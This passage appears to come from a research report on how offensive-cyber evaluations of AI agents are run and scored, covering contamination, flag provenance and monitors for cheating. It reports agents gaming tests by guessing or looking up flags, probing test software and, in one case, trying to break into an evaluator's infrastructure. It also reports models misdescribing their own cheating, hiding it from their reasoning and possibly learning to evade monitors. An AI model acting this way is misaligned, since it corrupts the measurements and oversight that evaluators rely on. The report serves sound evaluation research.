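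| Data poisoning | The authors train a model on internet data without checking whether someone has planted harmful examples there. | 20 (28%) |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data or grades the answers, and nobody checks its work. | 15 (21%) |
| Model collapse | The authors train a model on text that other models wrote, which can make its output worse and less varied. | 10 (14%) |

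The last column includes papers in which the reviewers thought a pitfall was likely or found it in only part of the work. Every paper had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

Model ambiguity explains much of this. It was present in 73.6% of the papers and partly present in another 12.5%, and none of them discussed it. A paper that names "GPT-4" without a date, for example, has this problem. The date matters because Evertz and colleagues found in experiments that snapshots with the same general name can behave quite differently. Model ambiguity is also among the easiest pitfalls to avoid, since researchers usually only have to write down which version they used.

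Data leakage covers what this report calls contamination and some related problems. The 65.2% rate includes suspected cases. In 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage but judged it likely, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Researchers who use a closed model often can't rule out leakage, because most developers don't disclose their training data. They could still have mentioned the possibility, but only ten of the 47 papers did. Leakage can inflate scores, as Evertz and colleagues confirmed by adding test data to a model's training data.

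The surrogate fallacy, assuming that results from the tested models hold for others, appeared in 47.2% of the papers. For instance, breaking the defences of a small open-weight model does not show that the same attack works on a large commercial one. Evertz and colleagues ask authors to limit their claims to the models they tested, unless they tested a varied and representative set.

Prompt sensitivity, at 31.9%, is harder to fix. A single prompt used for every model may suit one of them better than the others, but researchers who write a separate prompt for each model may work harder on the one they hope will win. Either approach can distort a comparison, so readers need to see the prompts.

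The two reviews give somewhat conflicting advice on which models to test. Happe and Cito suggest including an OpenAI model to make comparison with earlier studies easier, since nearly all of them used one. Evertz and colleagues prefer models whose training data is at least partly known, which favours other developers. The comparison with earlier work is also less useful if the earlier paper identifies its model only as "GPT-4", since the new result may come from a different snapshot.

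### How far the two reviews reach

Happe and Cito's sample has only 18 systems, so a single study shifts any of the percentages by more than five points. The sample is also early, and only two of the studies used a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The papers are not all independent, since Happe and Cito co-wrote three of them and Richard Fang's group wrote another three.

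*Chasing Shadows* covers a larger sample of 72 papers, but few of them resemble tests of hacking. Evertz and colleagues count 38 as research on the security and safety of language models themselves, such as attacks that trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Of the other 34, which use models for security work, 15 detect vulnerabilities, eight deal with fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs until it crashes), six repair vulnerabilities and five concern secure code. The review has no category for agents that attack systems, and it classifies PentestGPT, which is in both reviews, as vulnerability detection.

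This mixture matters because the rates vary by topic. On average, a paper on vulnerability repair had 27.8% of the nine pitfalls fully present, and a paper on fuzzing had 15.3%. Evertz and colleagues chose not to publish which paper had which pitfall, so a reader can't work out the rates for attacks alone. Happe and Cito's list of models offers limited evidence on one pitfall, model ambiguity. The list uses the papers' own names for the models, and only one of its OpenAI models, gpt-4-0125-preview, has a date.

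Neither review covers the tests that developers and government institutes ran on leading models in 2026, so the rates don't indicate how carefully AISI or Anthropic works.

### Has practice improved?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that testbeds have improved a great deal, but assessment methods much less. A survey by He and colleagues, which covers work up to June 2026, found 19 papers that mainly present benchmarks. The largest of these benchmarks, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, about a hundred times Happe and Cito's median. Newer benchmarks also tend to be more realistic. PACEbench, for example, includes multi-machine networks and firewalls that protect web applications.

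Scoring has changed less. Eleven of the 19 benchmarks mainly use pass or fail, or pass@k, and four give partial credit. The earlier review found a larger share tracking partial progress, six of 18, but the two counts are not fully comparable because Happe and Cito included any tracking of steps, while He and colleagues looked at each benchmark's main measure.

Research groups also still tend to test their systems on their own targets. PentestAgent, one of the systems in the survey, succeeded 74.2% of the time on its own set of 67 targets and 21% of the time on AutoPenBench. He et al. attribute the gap to the choice of benchmark. A rival system that scored 40% on AutoPenBench would look much worse than PentestAgent to anyone who knew only the 74.2% figure, even though it had done nearly twice as well on the same tasks.

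To get round this problem, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source attack systems and two baselines on the same challenges. The main comparison used one model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, so that differences in score would come from the harness. More than 15 researchers then spent four months reading over 1,500 logs, which the team released with its testing software. No study in Happe and Cito's sample offered nearly as much. Model use alone cost over $2,500.

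The two baselines, the general coding agents Kimi CLI and Claude Code, were given only short prompts. They scored 72 and 69, more than most of the systems that researchers had designed specially for attacks. Peng and colleagues also removed the libraries of security knowledge that six of the systems consult. Three of the six improved markedly, including Cruiser, which went from 42 points to 57. Researchers who test only their complete system would not notice that part of it lowers the score, and if they compare it only with PentestGPT, they may not notice that an ordinary coding agent does better. According to a survey by He and colleagues, none of the 81 papers it covers tests a commercial product for automated penetration testing on a shared benchmark.

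Studies by different groups remain hard to compare. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents for attack and defence, published between January 2023 and March 2026. They describe the field's assessment protocols as "often incomparable" and find that assessment has not kept pace with the agents' growing autonomy.

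*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) identifies 15 recurring faults in eight question-based security benchmarks. In five of the benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions were of a single type. For eight of the ten models tested, the score varied by up to 79.7 percentage points depending on which program extracted the answer from the model's reply.

Weak reporting is common well beyond security. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks for agents may be worse documented than older kinds. A small pilot audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and classical ones 0.66,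 though the auditors were not certain that their scoring scheme was right. No agent benchmark in the audit reported its costs, and none fully specified its harness, mainly because the papers identified the test environment by a label in a software repository. The repository's owner can move that label to new files at any time, so a team that later downloads the environment under the same label may run a different test.

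## Does a captured flag show that the model broke in?

When the agent broke into Lantern, the scorer checked only the string the agent submitted. It would have recorded the same success if the agent had found a copy of the flag in a public file, remembered or looked up a published solution, guessed the flag, or taken it from the test software.

Real agents try most of these. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its own tests in 2025 and saw that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Agents also tried to guess Cybench flags from clues in the task. All 14 models in that part of the analysis did so on at least one challenge, but none guessed correctly.

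Tests without flags have similar gaps. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a catalogued flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, and a program checks for the effect. In one task, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to send a specially formed request that would put the server into an endless loop. The model instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the program counted this as a success even though the attack did not use the flaw.

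Stronger models have gone further. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym had tried to obtain the benchmark's solutions, having correctly inferred that the company Hugging Face held them.

### Tracing a flag to its source

A tester can often see from the trace how the agent got the flag, but reading thousands of traces takes a long time. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Kimberly Milner and colleagues present CTF-ABACUS, a system that automates this work.

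In the study, a planner handed out work to other agents, so CTF-ABACUS first merges their records into one ordered trace. Each step in the trace is an action, such as a command, and the reply to it. The model's written reasoning does not count as a step, but the software keeps it because a flag may appear there first.

A language model then acts as judge and labels each step with a technique and a stage of a penetration test. In the Lantern run, fetching the front page would count as intelligence gathering, testing the search box as vulnerability analysis, and running the script that returned the administrator's note as exploitation.

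Next, CTF-ABACUS looks for the first step that really exploits the target and for the first appearance of the flag. Software can find the flag's first appearance directly in the trace. Identifying the first exploit takes judgement, so a model does it, and it must ignore sample flags and other false leads.

The verdict depends on where the flag came from and what happened before it was captured. If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the run is a genuine solve, as it was at Lantern. If the agent had read the flag in a public file on Lantern without attacking anything, the verdict would have been "undemonstrated exploit". A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. When a flag appears only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decide whether the model derived it, remembered it, guessed it or picked it up from other material in the run.

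### How many flags had an attack behind them

Milner and colleagues applied this method to 1,435 attempts by six leading models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, about one attempt per model on each challenge. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came from a verified exploit.

Across the four benchmarks, the share was 72.9%. Another 10.9% of the flags came from reasoning that human reviewers accepted as a valid derivation. The remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases the challenge had exposed the flag, and in 17 the model got it from memory or an outside source.

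Throwing out badly built challenges would not solve most of the problem, because only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had mixed results, meaning that models captured some of the flags with a verified exploit and others without one. One model may attack a website properly while another happens to find the flag in a file, so testers have to check the runs as well as the challenge.

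Every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points when Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a verified exploit. (The paper prints these figures as percentages, but they fit its other totals only as percentage points.) The drop depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, averaging 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF, so a reader can't correct other published scores by subtracting a standard amount.

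The order of the models changed too. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On challenges from Hack The Box, it was −0.06. With only six models, a few swaps between models with close scores can lower the correlation a lot, so these numbers are better evidence that the old rankings were fragile than that the new ones are right.

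Cybench had the largest unsupported share, 31.0%, and the lowest recovery rate, 36% of runs for the median model. That recovery rate is surprisingly low given that Kassianik and colleagues had measured 86.4% on Cybench with DeepSeek v4 Flash and a lower spending limit, so a fault in the set-up may have hindered the agents. In one Cybench run that the paper describes, the agent could not reach the target and copied the flag from a published solution. An agent that cannot reach the target can only get the flag by a shortcut, so faulty set-ups would raise the unsupported share.

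### Flags that a model works out in its head

The strict score also removes the 115 flags that models derived by reasoning, which make up about two fifths of the drop. For example, if a challenge hides its flag behind a weak cipher, a model might decode the text in its written reasoning without running a program. The model has then solved the puzzle, but the trace contains no exploit.

All six models derived the flag in this way on a challenge called rev-76, and all six found the flag exposed on another, robust_cbc. The strict score gives no credit for either, although only rev-76 required the models to solve anything. If the score counted derived flags, the average drop would shrink from about 21 points to about 12.

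If a model derives a flag without attacking the target, whether the flag should count depends on what the test is for. A tester who wants to know if a model can break weak encryption should accept a correct derivation. But a derivation is weak evidence that an agent can attack a running system, because the agent never had to make anything work on the target. It is also hard to rule out that the model remembered the answer and then wrote a plausible derivation for it.

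### How reliable are the verdicts?

The judges are language models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models tested. Milner and colleagues repeated everything with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge to keep either judge from favouring models from its own developer. An automated audit gave the reconstructed runs an average of 98.3 out of 100 for how well their labels fitted the traces, but the auditor came from the same model family as the judge, so it may miss the same errors.

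The human check is better evidence. Security researchers judged 92 cases again without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts, though the second figure is rough because the sample probably contained only about 15 such cases. If the same error rates held for all the flags, about 50 genuine solves would be reclassified and about 20 other flags would become genuine solves, so the verified share would fall only from 73% to about 70%. That share is therefore fairly reliable, but the verdict on a single run can easily be wrong.

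A more serious weakness is that the judges did not have the official solutions. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a similar tool that CAISI built. Three language models read each trace and rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. At first the reviewers raised many false alarms on CTF challenges, because organisers hide flags in so many ways. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers became much more reliable once they could read the intended solutions.

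A judge in CTF-ABACUS has no such help. If the intended solution to an easy forensics task is to search a file for readable text, the judge may mistake it for a shortcut. Milner and colleagues concede that on trivial challenges, an intended solution and a shortcut can look alike even to a human reviewer.

They also tried a simpler method, which searches only the command that first produced the flag for keywords. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags supported by an exploit and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless. The same command can be real analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, depending on what the agent did before.

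### Agents that break the rules

An agent that reads a flag in a public file on the target may be following the rules, in which case the test builder is at fault. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and is a shortcut to the goal. At Lantern, an agent would be allowed to attack the website but not the computer that runs the scorer. Calling an action cheating does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

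AISI had a language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and mark any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed cases.

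The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the rate depends largely on how developers train their models.

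These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they do not mean that AISI's scores are 8% to 14% too high. AISI's staff also read the records by hand before they publish a result on a model's abilities. As far as they know, no model has cheated its way to a published result without being caught, but they can't know about cheating that both they and the monitor missed.

The most extreme attempt came in a task that AISI had misconfigured, making it unsolvable. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. If an agent submits the right flag for an unsolvable task, the tester knows it took a shortcut.

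### Can testers ask the model, or read its reasoning?

When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, their answers about their own cheating were inconsistent. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but called it allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

A model's account can also mislead a human reviewer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a small, tentative experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that were not about hacking. An automated grader had marked some runs as cheating, and the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first blamed the grader. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misstated numbers in its own code, which concealed what its solutions did.

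Written reasoning is more useful, but mainly when it contains something suspicious. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that a model followed the rules. In AISI's study, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself controls how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Reasoning about the rules also did not always stop a model from breaking them. GPT-5.6 Sol once considered whether a certain step would break the rules, then took a different step that also broke them.

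A tester therefore has to look at what the agent did. The commands and replies in the trace are harder to misrepresent than the model's comments on them, but they can still leave it unclear whether an action was within the rules.

### What score should a cheating run get?

How evaluators score a detected shortcut can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

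METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several long tasks then have no data. METR (2026) considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

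Each scoring rule assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underrate a strong model that chose the shortcut. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have solved all of those tasks. Leaving the run out assumes that the model cheats as readily on easy tasks as on hard ones. Repeating the tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than any of these rules, but would take more time.

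Clearer rules also help, since METR believes that a task's wording affects how often a model cheats. CAISI found that its own instructions for CVE-Bench were too strict because they forbade agents to look up any further information. Human researchers would normally download a program's source code, and banning normal methods would make a model look weaker than it is. The instructions were also too loose, because they didn't say that the agent had to use the catalogued flaw. The new version allows the source code, bans published exploits, and states that causing the effect without using that flaw counts as a failure.

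Some newer models cheat far less. OpenAI built a test based on ExploitGym to see whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the rate at 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Other developers' models can still cheat much more often. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that in tests of general tasks by the safety firm Gray Swan, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the scoring in 62.8% of scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

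A low rate of shortcuts can have more than one cause. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, and in 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark. If a model takes fewer shortcuts because it behaves well during tests, its score is easier to trust. But METR warns that a fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models have learned to avoid detection, which would make the scores less trustworthy than before.

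### Partial credit and the expected route

Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide real ability, so some benchmarks give partial credit for each milestone on a list. In AutoPenBench, the agent passes some milestones by running a specified command and others by achieving a result.

Happe and Cito object that such lists present an attack as a single sequence of steps. Attackers work on several routes at once, go back when one fails, and may reach the same machine in different ways. Security specialists therefore often draw attacks as trees or graphs.

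Suppose Lantern's builder gives a quarter of the credit for each of four steps: opening an account, noticing that the site trusts the browser's value, reading the administrator's note and submitting the flag. An agent that completes the first two steps but can't exploit the weakness gets 50%. An agent that skips those steps, resets the administrator's password through a flaw the builder overlooked, reads the note and submits the flag also gets 50%, even though it broke in.

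Milestones that name a command also become outdated. Newer models learn newer tools from their training data, so a list from a few years ago may miss more of their progress than it does of older models' progress. This would make the field seem to advance more slowly than it does. Happe and Cito advise builders to define milestones by their results instead, and to state what an agent needs before it can attempt each one and what it can attempt afterwards, for example in a flow diagram. This allows several routes, but only those the builder has thought of.

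A language model can compare a run with the solution more flexibly. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and lets the agents choose their targets. Afterwards, a model compares the agent's findings with the published solution to each challenge and marks every stage of the attack as covered, partly covered or not covered. This model could recognise that an agent had used a different tool for the same purpose. An agent that broke in by another route might still have several stages marked as not covered, so it helps that *CTFExplorer* reports the number of correct flags separately.

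CTF-ABACUS has an advantage here because its judges do not compare the run with an official solution, so they can accept an exploit that the builder never expected. Its stage labels also give some idea of how far failed runs got. On Cybench, the median model reached the exploitation stage in 70% of runs, about twice as often as it recovered a flag. But an agent can reach that stage with an exploit that doesn't work, so the 70% is only weak evidence of how close the agents came to the flag.

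## Had the model already seen the answers?

Suppose a player had published a solution to Lantern before the developer trained the model. The agent might then go straight to the value in the visitor's browser because the model had been trained on that solution. The server would still return the administrator's note only after a real exploit, so someone auditing the trace would count the run as a genuine solve. But the run would show only that the model can repeat a published attack, not that it could find such a weakness in a website its training data didn't describe.

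Contamination means that the training data included the task or its solution. An agent with internet access can also look up the solution during the test, even if the task appeared long after the model's training ended. CAISI treats the two as separate problems. A lookup normally leaves a web request in the trace, and testers can prevent most lookups by blocking the network. Recall from training only occasionally leaves clear evidence. Peng and colleagues describe a pattern that the developers of EnIGMA, an agent for CTF challenges, reported. The model writes a command, makes up the computer's reply and may produce a memorised flag without contacting the target.

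### What can a tester learn about the training data?

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so testers can usually judge only by dates. Each model has a training cutoff, the date up to which its developer collected data. If a task was online before then, the model may have trained on it, but an outsider can rarely confirm this or rule it out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a score should attach a record of possible contamination. "Unknown" would be a valid answer, but the record should give the reason, for example that no outsider could know or that the tester didn't check.

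Training data can help a model on a test even if it doesn't contain the test itself. Many security tasks use flaws from the public CVE catalogue. A tester could turn one of these flaws into a new task and keep the task secret, but the training data might still include the original report, the fix and articles about both. Angulo and colleagues had two coders check how system cards, benchmark papers and outside test reports deal with contamination. Of 38 documents, 5% fully addressed the possibility that the tasks had leaked, and none covered every form of contamination the coders checked for. The coders often disagreed, so the 5% is a rough figure.

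One way to look for contamination is to ask a model to complete a text that it may have memorised. Evertz and colleagues tried this with PrimeVul, a collection of real flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and of 100 notes in which programmers described their changes. No model completed any of them, even approximately. GPT-3.5 Turbo still failed on the notes after extra training meant to bring out memorised text. Evertz and colleagues conclude that contamination was unlikely in this case.

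Their result is a reason not to assume that models have memorised everything that was public. But it is mainly evidence against word-for-word recall, and a model can do better on a test just by remembering that a certain function had a flaw. Other detection methods look for statistical signs of contamination in a model's answers to a whole benchmark. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* notes that these methods cannot establish whether a particular solve was contaminated.

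### How much can leaked answers raise a score?

Evertz and colleagues also leaked test data on purpose to measure the effect directly. They used a small model, CodeT5+, to classify functions as vulnerable or safe in PrimeVul and two similar collections, Devign and DiverseVul. For each collection, they trained one copy on 60% of the functions and tested it on a separate 20%. They then trained five more copies, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test functions to the training data.

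They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of the functions the model flags as vulnerable that are vulnerable. Recall, *R*, is the share of the vulnerable functions that the model flags. The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1. If a collection has 80 vulnerable functions and the model flags 50 functions, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62.

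Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Memorisation alone could produce a gain of this size. If a model with an F1 score of 0.5 memorised a fifth of the test functions perfectly and did no better on the rest, its score would rise to about 0.6.

These numbers don't carry over to hacking tests. CodeT5+ made ten passes over the leaked functions in training devoted to this one task, while a large model may train on the solution to a CTF challenge once, among a vast number of other documents. Memorizing a yes-or-no answer is also easier than carrying out an attack with many steps. But a model that has memorized a single flag can get credit for a full solve.

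### Old challenges and live contests

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in competitions that were still running, so no model could have trained on the challenges. Their software, also called CTFusion, enters all the agents through one team account but keeps a separate record for each, so an agent can still attempt a challenge that another has solved. It sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later flags itself. The human competitors therefore see the six agents as one extra team on the scoreboard.

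Lee and colleagues chose five online contests from July and August 2025. They combined three models with two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. For comparison, they ran the same combinations on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark made from contests between 2017 and 2023.

| Model | Harness | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
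|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.66% | 19.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 14.44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.11% | 12.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 10.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.82% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.68% | 12.78% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination did better on the old challenges, and the overall gap is too large to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 66 solves in 1,056 cases for the live contests and 156 in 1,080 for the old benchmark, where a case is one combination's work on one challenge.

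Contamination could explain the gap, since many of the old challenges had public solutions and all three models had training cutoffs in 2024 or 2025. But the live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each contest a weight based on participation, results and votes, and players use this weight as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues consider these averages broadly comparable.

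The live average, however, combines contests with very different weights. Three had weights of about 25, and the other two had weights of 55 and 69. At SekaiCTF, the contest with a weight of 55, only one of the six combinations solved anything. Leaving that contest out would raise the live success rate to at most about 7.8%, still little more than half the rate on the old benchmark, so this one hard contest does not explain the gap. But the weights are a poor guide to how hard the individual challenges were for a language model. The mix of challenges matters too, because on the old benchmark the agents did much better at analysing compiled programs than at forensics. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

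### What happened when agents could search the web

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on the old benchmark. Its success rate rose from 12.59% (68 of 540 cases) to 24.07% (130 of 540). The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it used a published solution. For one challenge, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags.

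The 71 attempts could account for the whole increase of 62 solves only if nearly all of them led to solves that the agent would otherwise have missed. Some of the searches were legitimate. On one challenge, for example, the agent found general guides to exploiting compiled programs and applied them to the target, much as human players look up techniques during a contest.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how often agents look for answers without being told to, because the prompt instructed the agent to start every plan with a web search and gave researching "techniques and solutions" as an example of a first step. CAISI searched the logs of its own Cybench tests and found only four solves that came from online solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, put the share at 0.3% or more of the runs.

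Blocking the internet would have prevented the copying, but testers can misconfigure the block. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a test network that blocked most of the web but left GitHub open, so the model could reach the solutions there.

### Can a prompt switch off a model's memory?

Lee and colleagues also tried to measure recall by adding an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on reasoning alone. They changed nothing else. With GPT-4.1, the success rate on the old benchmark fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. Together, the two models solved 35 of 360 cases instead of 49, a relative drop of 29%.

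Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of D-CIPHER's success came from memorized solutions. But a model can't delete a memory on request, so it may have kept using what it had memorized. The instruction could also have lowered the score for other reasons. It forbids "any pre-trained knowledge", which would include how to use a debugger or what a common flaw looks like. A model that followed this literally might have solved fewer challenges even if it had never seen any of them. This could be tested by adding the same instruction in a live contest, where the models have no memorized solutions. If the score fell there as well, the instruction must affect more than recall.

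The drop of 3.9 percentage points may also be partly or wholly due to chance. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 2.4 points. The drop is then about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The agents attempted the same challenges under both prompts, so comparing the results challenge by challenge could be more informative. If all 35 solves were on challenges that the agents had also solved with the original prompt, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

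All three models were also weak by 2026 standards, and memory may matter more or less for stronger ones, so halving a 2026 score on an old benchmark wouldn't be a reliable correction for contamination. The risk of lookups may have grown, though, because o3 and GPT-5 were among the most capable models in CAISI's logs.

### Testing on flaws that are newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a flaw that became public after its training cutoff, and OpenAI relied on this when it tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, but OpenAI warns in its system card that contamination may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different flaw from a later year and used that one to run its own code. An attacker could do the same to an outdated browser, but the run did not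 show that Astra could exploit the assigned flaw.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch page for Astra. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the test's limit of 300 turns and says that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Using that higher score reduces Astra's lead from about seven times to about three.

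The two tests measure different things, so their results do not show that 61 points of Astra's original score came from memory. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit and combines the results of five attempts, while the newer test measures how often the model manages to run its own code. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%.

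The test is much better evidence that Astra can write exploits without having seen a solution in training. Astra also discovered two previously unreported flaws during the test and used them in its attacks, so no published solution could have helped with those. However, outsiders can't verify the training cutoff OpenAI gives, and a cutoff doesn't stop an agent from looking up a flaw during the test.

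The main drawback of such a test is that it quickly goes out of date. The training data of a model trained in 2027 may include descriptions of all 20 flaws, so testers need to collect and prepare new ones for each generation of models. They can only use flaws made public since the cutoff, and there may be few of these. If next year's flaws happen to be easier, a higher score won't mean that the models have improved.

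### Changing old tasks and writing new ones

Altering an old task takes less work than writing a new one. Happe and Cito recommend random names and passwords, which work well against remembered strings. If each copy of Lantern had its own flag, a memorised flag would fail. But even with new names, the model might still remember that the site trusts a value in the visitor's browser.

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF without changing the attack that solves them. They tested 13 combinations of models and settings. Renaming parts of the code and inserting extra code made little difference, which suggests that the models didn't depend on recognising the exact text. The models may have worked out the solutions or remembered the method. Heavier obfuscation did lower the success rate, but obfuscated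 code is harder to analyse even for a model that has never seen the original, so the drop isn't clear evidence of contamination. Honarvar and colleagues attribute it to the more sophisticated tool use that these versions require.

Canary strings, the markers that Happe and Cito also recommend, take almost no effort to add. Developers can search their training data for them and remove any file that contains one. If a model can reproduce a marker, it almost certainly trained on text that contained it. If it can't, the tester learns little, as with the PrimeVul functions. Canaries also depend on developers to do the filtering, and they miss solutions published elsewhere, because a player who explains on a blog how to break into Lantern has no reason to copy the marker.

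Testers can avoid old solutions altogether by writing new tasks. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) has 15 original challenges that cover all 14 categories in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Eleven of the challenges are public. The other four were withheld mainly because they could help someone train a model to attack, but testers can also use them if later models train on the public ones.

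The secret challenges are also the four hardest, so a model should do worse on them even if it hadn't memorised the public ones. A gap in performance that widened after the public challenges appeared, by more than the difference in difficulty could explain, would be better evidence of contamination than the gap alone.

Original tasks take work to write, so they tend to be few. ATT&CK lists 637 techniques and sub-techniques, and 15 challenges can cover only about 2% of them. Testers can get more tasks from the same work by making variants. SRE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's tests of Astra, has 262 compiled programs made from 19 that its builders wrote privately. The agent has to work out what each program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, which shows that a high score isn't necessarily a sign of contamination. However, keeping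 the tasks private means other teams can't easily check the test.

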